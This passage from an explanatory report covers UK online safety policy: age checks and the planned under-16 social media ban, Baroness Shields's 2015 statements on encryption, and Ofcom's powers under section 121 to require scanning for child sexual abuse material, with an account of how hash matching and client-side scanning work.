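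Aylo's main argument against the rules is that they send people to sites that ignore the law, and it gave this reason in January 2026 when it said it would close its UK sites to new users. Ofcom's data partly support the argument, since many sites that introduced checks lost a lot of traffic while some without them grew. Ofcom responds that the checks appear to put many children off, and that search engines, app stores and operating systems may also need to play a part. The shift in traffic is a stronger reason to act faster against sites that ignore the law than to drop the checks, because dropping them would reopen the largest sites to children.

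Privacy was a major complaint in the summer of 2025, when more than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Act. The Government refused. Defenders of the checks reply that data protection law applies to them and that a site only needs to learn whether the user is an adult. The Discord breach weakens this argument, because the photos came from people who had sent in documents to appeal a system's mistake about their age. Ofcom found that many services offer no appeals process and wants them to introduce one. Appeals would be fairer to adults, but they would create more collections of ID photos unless services delete them promptly.

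### The votes of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 Shields voted in favour in five divisions on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, according to UK Parliament. One was about social media for under-16s. The Lords had already passed an amendment giving ministers 12 months to make all regulated user-to-user services use highly effective age assurance to keep under-16s out. The Commons rejected it and proposed instead that ministers could choose to restrict children's access. In that division, the Lords voted by 266 to 141 for Motion G1, from the Conservative peer Lord Nash, to insist on their version. The motion also dropped a separate Lords amendment that would have banned the supply of VPNs to under-18s.

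The other four divisions concerned schools, according to the debate on Parallel Parliament. Peers voted by 205 to 147 to insist on a ban on mobile phones during the school day, which its supporters linked to social media. They also backed a review of school uniform costs (200 to 150) and limits on an official's power to cut a school's admission numbers (207 to 148). They rejected a proposal to require parents to get the council's permission to home-educate a child who had ever been the subject of care proceedings (163 to 195).

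Shields's vote on Motion G1 is the most direct evidence of her position on age limits for social media, but it doesn't prove that she wanted a ban. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, said that many peers who opposed a ban were supporting the amendment to push the Government into doing more. Voting Content was also the Conservative party line. UK Parliament's voting list shows that 161 Conservatives voted Content and none voted against. Lord Stevenson, who had questioned Shields in 2015, was one of five Labour peers who voted Content, against their own Government.

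The Houses settled the dispute on 28 April. Digital Policy Alert's *House of Lords agree amendment requiring under-16 social media restrictions* (2026) records that the Lords accepted a Commons version that requires ministers to use the power. Shields's voting record shows no vote on the bill that month.

The Government announced a social media ban for under-16s on 15 June 2026. According to *Childhood first* (2026), a press release from the culture department (DCMS), the Government will lay the regulations before Parliament on 8 December, and they will take effect on 26 May 2027 if both Houses approve them. The Government expects the ban to cover accounts on YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest, but not messaging or music apps. It also plans to lay further regulations by May on livestreaming and contact with strangers. These would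 switch off autoplay and set overnight curfews by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, who could change the settings.

DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) says many adults will not need a new check, for example because their account is linked to a credit card or is more than 16 years old. Teenagers just over the age limit will have fewer ways to prove their age. A 16-year-old who looks 14 on camera is too young for a credit card and may not have a passport or driving licence. The Government asked Ofcom to assess by October 2026 which methods work at that age.

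## Encryption and the detection of child sexual abuse

In October 2015 Shields told the Lords that the Government would not weaken encryption and that companies must be able to decrypt messages when presented with a warrant. These two positions are hard to reconcile for end-to-end encryption, because only the sender and the recipient can decrypt the messages. End-to-end encryption also prevents services from using their main method of finding images of child sexual abuse. The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom a power it could use to require services to look for these images even in encrypted messages.

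### Hash matching and device scanning

Services find known abuse images by hash matching. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the online safety minister, Murray (2026), described this as comparing content with a database of known illegal material. Analysts at a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, first confirm that an image shows abuse. Software then converts the image into a hash, a string of digits that works as a fingerprint, and the charity gives companies the hash rather than the image. When someone uploads a photo, the service calculates its hash, checks it against the charity's hashes, and can block the photo if it finds a match. Since April 2026, user-to-user services have also had to report to the National Crime Agency any abuse they detect.

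An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so cropping a picture would prevent a match. Services therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the picture does. A simple version shrinks the photo to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. It compares each square with the one to its right and writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 otherwise, which gives 64 digits. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three digits, while two unrelated photos differ in about 32. The service picks a threshold, say eight, and treats two photos as a match if their hashes differ in fewer digits than that. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent photos.

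Even rare mistakes add up on a large service. Suppose people send a billion photos a day, 500 of them known abuse images, and the system catches 95% of those but wrongly flags one innocent photo in a million. Each day it would correctly flag 475 photos and wrongly flag about 1,000, so about two-thirds of the flagged photos would be innocent. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent photo in a billion, it would make about one such mistake a day.

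End-to-end encryption stops this check from working on the company's servers. The sender's phone encrypts the photo with a key that the company does not hold, and the same photo produces different scrambled data each time, so the hash of that data matches nothing. The company can still see some things outside the messages, such as profile pictures and reports from recipients.

Client-side scanning checks photos on the user's device before they are encrypted. The company still cannot read ordinary messages, but its software inspects every photo and can alert someone when it finds a match. Apple announced such a system in 2021 for photos being uploaded to iCloud. It planned to examine an account only after about 30 matches, and put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Researchers soon produced unrelated images with matching hashes. Apple shelved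 the plan in 2022 after criticism (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

### Shields's answers of 27 October 2015

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, asked the Government to assess the case for the strongest encryption "with no back door access". Shields replied that the Government recognised the "essential role" of strong encryption in protecting personal data and online transactions. She said it did not advocate or require a back-door key, or support "arbitrarily weakening" the security of internet services, because such tools "threaten the integrity of the internet itself". She added that the law already required companies to be able to provide targeted access, under a warrant, to the communications of people planning crimes or serious harm. Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2015) reproduces the exchange from Hansard.

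Strasburger pointed out that the Prime Minister, David Cameron, had said three times that he would ban any communication "we cannot read". Shields denied that this meant banning encryption. She said Cameron was concerned that many companies were building end-to-end encrypted services "and not retaining the keys". The aim, she said, was for companies to be able to access communications on their networks when they received a warrant, not to create back doors.

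When Lord West of Spithead, a Labour peer and former security minister, raised the Islamic State group's use of WhatsApp, Shields called the move towards end-to-end encryption "alarming" and said it was "absolutely essential" that companies could decrypt messages for law enforcement "in extremis". Asked next about the recent cyberattack on TalkTalk, she said it showed how important encryption was in protecting citizens and infrastructure. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked her to confirm that forthcoming legislation would neither weaken encryption nor provide back doors to it. She replied, "I can confirm that there is no intention to do that." She also told the Earl of Erroll that military-grade encryption was becoming easy to use, and promised to look at recommending simpler forms for official messages.

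The Register's *'Govt will not pass laws to ban encryption'* (2015) led with her assurance to Clement-Jones, but its headline left out her demand for access. The two positions are compatible for a service that holds the keys, such as an ordinary email provider, which can protect messages from thieves and still open one account under a warrant. End-to-end encryption rules this out, because if WhatsApp kept a key that could open its users' messages, those messages would no longer be end-to-end encrypted. Security engineers consider a retained key a back door, so Shields could deny wanting a back door only by using the term more narrowly than they do.

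Eight days later the Government published its draft Investigatory Powers Bill. The resulting 2016 Act lets ministers, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval, require a telecoms operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. This power is much closer to the access Shields described than anything in the Online Safety Act.

### WeProtect

Shields founded WeProtect in 2014, before she became a minister, and the Government hosted its first summit in London that December. In 2016 WeProtect merged with an alliance led by the US Department of Justice and the European Commission, and in 2020 it became an independent organisation. It encourages countries to build up their laws, policing and support for victims together, and publishes regular assessments of the threat to children.

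In 2018, Facebook Messenger accounted for nearly 12 million of the 18.4 million reports of abuse material worldwide. The alliance's *Global Threat Assessment* of 2019 warned that these reports could disappear if end-to-end encryption became the default, because existing detection tools did not work with it.

The assessment gives the alliance's position, which may not be Shields's own, particularly because the alliance's members include both governments seeking access to messages and companies that encrypt them.

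### What a technology notice can require

Section 121 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom issue a notice ordering a particular service to deal with terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. Under the Act, Ofcom must consider the notice "necessary and proportionate". A notice about terrorism can cover only content that users communicate publicly, but one about child sexual abuse can also cover private messages, which is why the power matters for encryption.

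Ofcom can require a service to use accredited technology, a tool that Ofcom or a body it appoints has checked against minimum standards of accuracy set by the Government. For child sexual abuse, Ofcom can instead require the service to develop or find a tool. A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the duty to develop or find a tool requires "best endeavours", so a company that tried properly and failed would have complied.

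Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert who advises on whether to issue it and what it should require. Ofcom must then send the company a warning notice and consider its response. It must also weigh how much child sexual abuse material is on the service, the effect on privacy and free expression, and whether less intrusive measures would work. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

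Ofcom's *Draft minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA* (child sexual exploitation and abuse) proposed an audit of technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. A tool could do well on all four and still expose private messages, so accreditation alone would not show that it was safe to use. Ofcom would have to judge the tool's safety when deciding whether the notice was proportionate.

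On 6 September 2023, at the bill's third reading, Lord Parkinson told the Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where compliance was technically feasible and an accredited tool could detect only child sexual abuse content. If no suitable tool existed, Ofcom could still require a company to work on one. Elizabeth Greenberg of the technology site DIGIT, citing the *Financial Times*, described this as a "major U-turn". That was too strong, because ministers left the power in the bill and denied having changed their policy, but Parkinson had publicly accepted a limit that critics could hold Ofcom to.

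### Amendment 258ZA

Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat and former Facebook executive, wanted someone other than Ofcom to examine disputed notices. Under amendment 258ZA, a company that believed a notice would materially affect its users' private communications could have asked the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to review it (UK Parliament, *Corrected Fifth Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2023). The Commissioner would have consulted Ofcom, the company and its UK users, then assessed the notice against human rights, data protection and electronic privacy law. The findings would have been published in a report, with advice to Ofcom on drafting and carrying out the notice.

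In the debate of 19 July 2023, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *All 22 Lord Allan of Hallam contributions to the Online Safety Act*, Allan described three kinds of company. Some would be willing to scan but slow to start, and would move faster under the threat of a notice. Others would want a formal order to protect them if someone challenged the scanning in court. Neither kind would need the amendment. He was concerned about the third kind, a company that believed the required tool would endanger its users. Ofcom could not settle that argument, he said, because it "will always be defending what it is doing".

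Parkinson answered that Ofcom could already consult the Commissioner as a skilled person, and that a report on one company's systems would be more useful than general advice. This addressed the need for expertise but not Allan's point about independence, because Ofcom would decide whom to ask. Open Rights Group's *Disappointment as peers fail to protect privacy on encrypted chats* dismissed the skilled person's report as adding little.

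Allan's proposal was also modest. The Commissioner could have advised on a notice but not blocked it, and the amendment would not have suspended the notice during the review. Lord Stevenson, for Labour, and Clement-Jones had proposed a stricter check, which would have required a Judicial Commissioner to approve notices in advance. Strasburger, Clement-Jones and Erroll, who had all questioned Shields in 2015, voted for amendment 258ZA, but the House rejected it.

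### The arguments over scanning private messages

Child-protection groups argue first that encryption prevents reports of suspected abuse. The US clearing house for these reports, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from companies bundling related reports, but the number of reported incidents also fell by about 7 million, and the centre linked some of this decline to Meta's encryption of Messenger. Supporters of device scanning argue that no other method can find images exchanged on encrypted services.

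Privacy groups reply that companies can act on user reports, suspicious accounts and public profile pictures without reading messages. These methods can catch an adult who approaches a child, because the child may report it. They are much less effective when two offenders exchange images, since neither will report the other. The supporters are therefore largely right about known images in private chats, but hash matching would not detect grooming or newly made images.

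Security engineers and civil-liberties groups object that any back door for the authorities will also let others in. EFF, a US digital rights group, warned peers in a joint briefing with Liberty and other groups that criminals, rogue employees, domestic abusers and authoritarian governments would exploit back doors. Lord Moylan, a Conservative, told the Lords that hostile states had the resources to exploit them. His amendment would have barred any notice that required a service to weaken or remove end-to-end encryption, but he did not put it to a vote. Signal, WhatsApp and Apple opposed the powers. Some companies said they would leave the UK rather than offer a less secure service, according to IET's *Lords amend Ofcom's powers to scan encrypted messages*.

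In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at the UK's cyber security and signals intelligence agencies, argued that device scanning could be safe in many situations. Scanning doesn't require a stored key that a thief could steal, so the warning about creating an opening in encryption applies less directly to it. Controlling which images phones look for is a harder problem. The list stores each image as a string of digits, so users cannot tell what pictures are on it, and a government that can require a phone to look for abuse images could later require it to look for political ones. Safeguards such as independent audits of the list would help, but only if future governments kept them.

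### Ofcom's work by late 2026

Ofcom has almost certainly not issued a technology notice. The *Technology accreditation feasibility study report*, published by Ofcom, says that the regulator needs an accreditation scheme before it can issue one. Ofcom gave the Government its final advice on accuracy in May 2026, and the Government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. In mid-November, Martin reported that Ofcom had not announced the accreditation of any tool. Ofcom cannot order a service to use scanning technology until a tool is accredited.

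Ofcom has extended detection through its codes of practice. On 16 November Murray put before Parliament new measures that recommend hash matching for more services, including pornography sites, and tools to find previously unidentified abuse images. If Parliament approves them, they will take effect in February 2027. Martin explains that the measures on previously unidentified images cover only publicly shared content. For encrypted group chats, a service may judge the whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a police report. Ofcom accepts that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

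Campaigners had asked Ofcom to go further and require scanning on phones. Ofcom said the Act gave it no power to regulate devices, but left open the use of section 121 for private messages. A notice under that section goes to the provider of a service, so it could in principle require a messaging company to put a scanner in its own app without imposing a duty on the phone's maker.

### Section 121 and her words of 2015

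In 2015 Shields defended targeted access, in which the authorities would obtain a warrant for a suspect and the company would decrypt that person's messages. A technology notice needs no warrant, as Moylan complained, and could lead to checks on the messages of everyone who uses a service. But it covers a much narrower range of private content and gives the police no general right to read a suspect's conversations.

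Section 121 also does not require companies to retain encryption keys, which was Shields's main concern. A notice requiring device scanning would break her assurance about weakening encryption only if scanning before encryption counts as weakening it, and nobody asked her in 2015 whether it does. She did not mention the power in the Lords while the bill was going through, or in her 2022 essay praising the bill.
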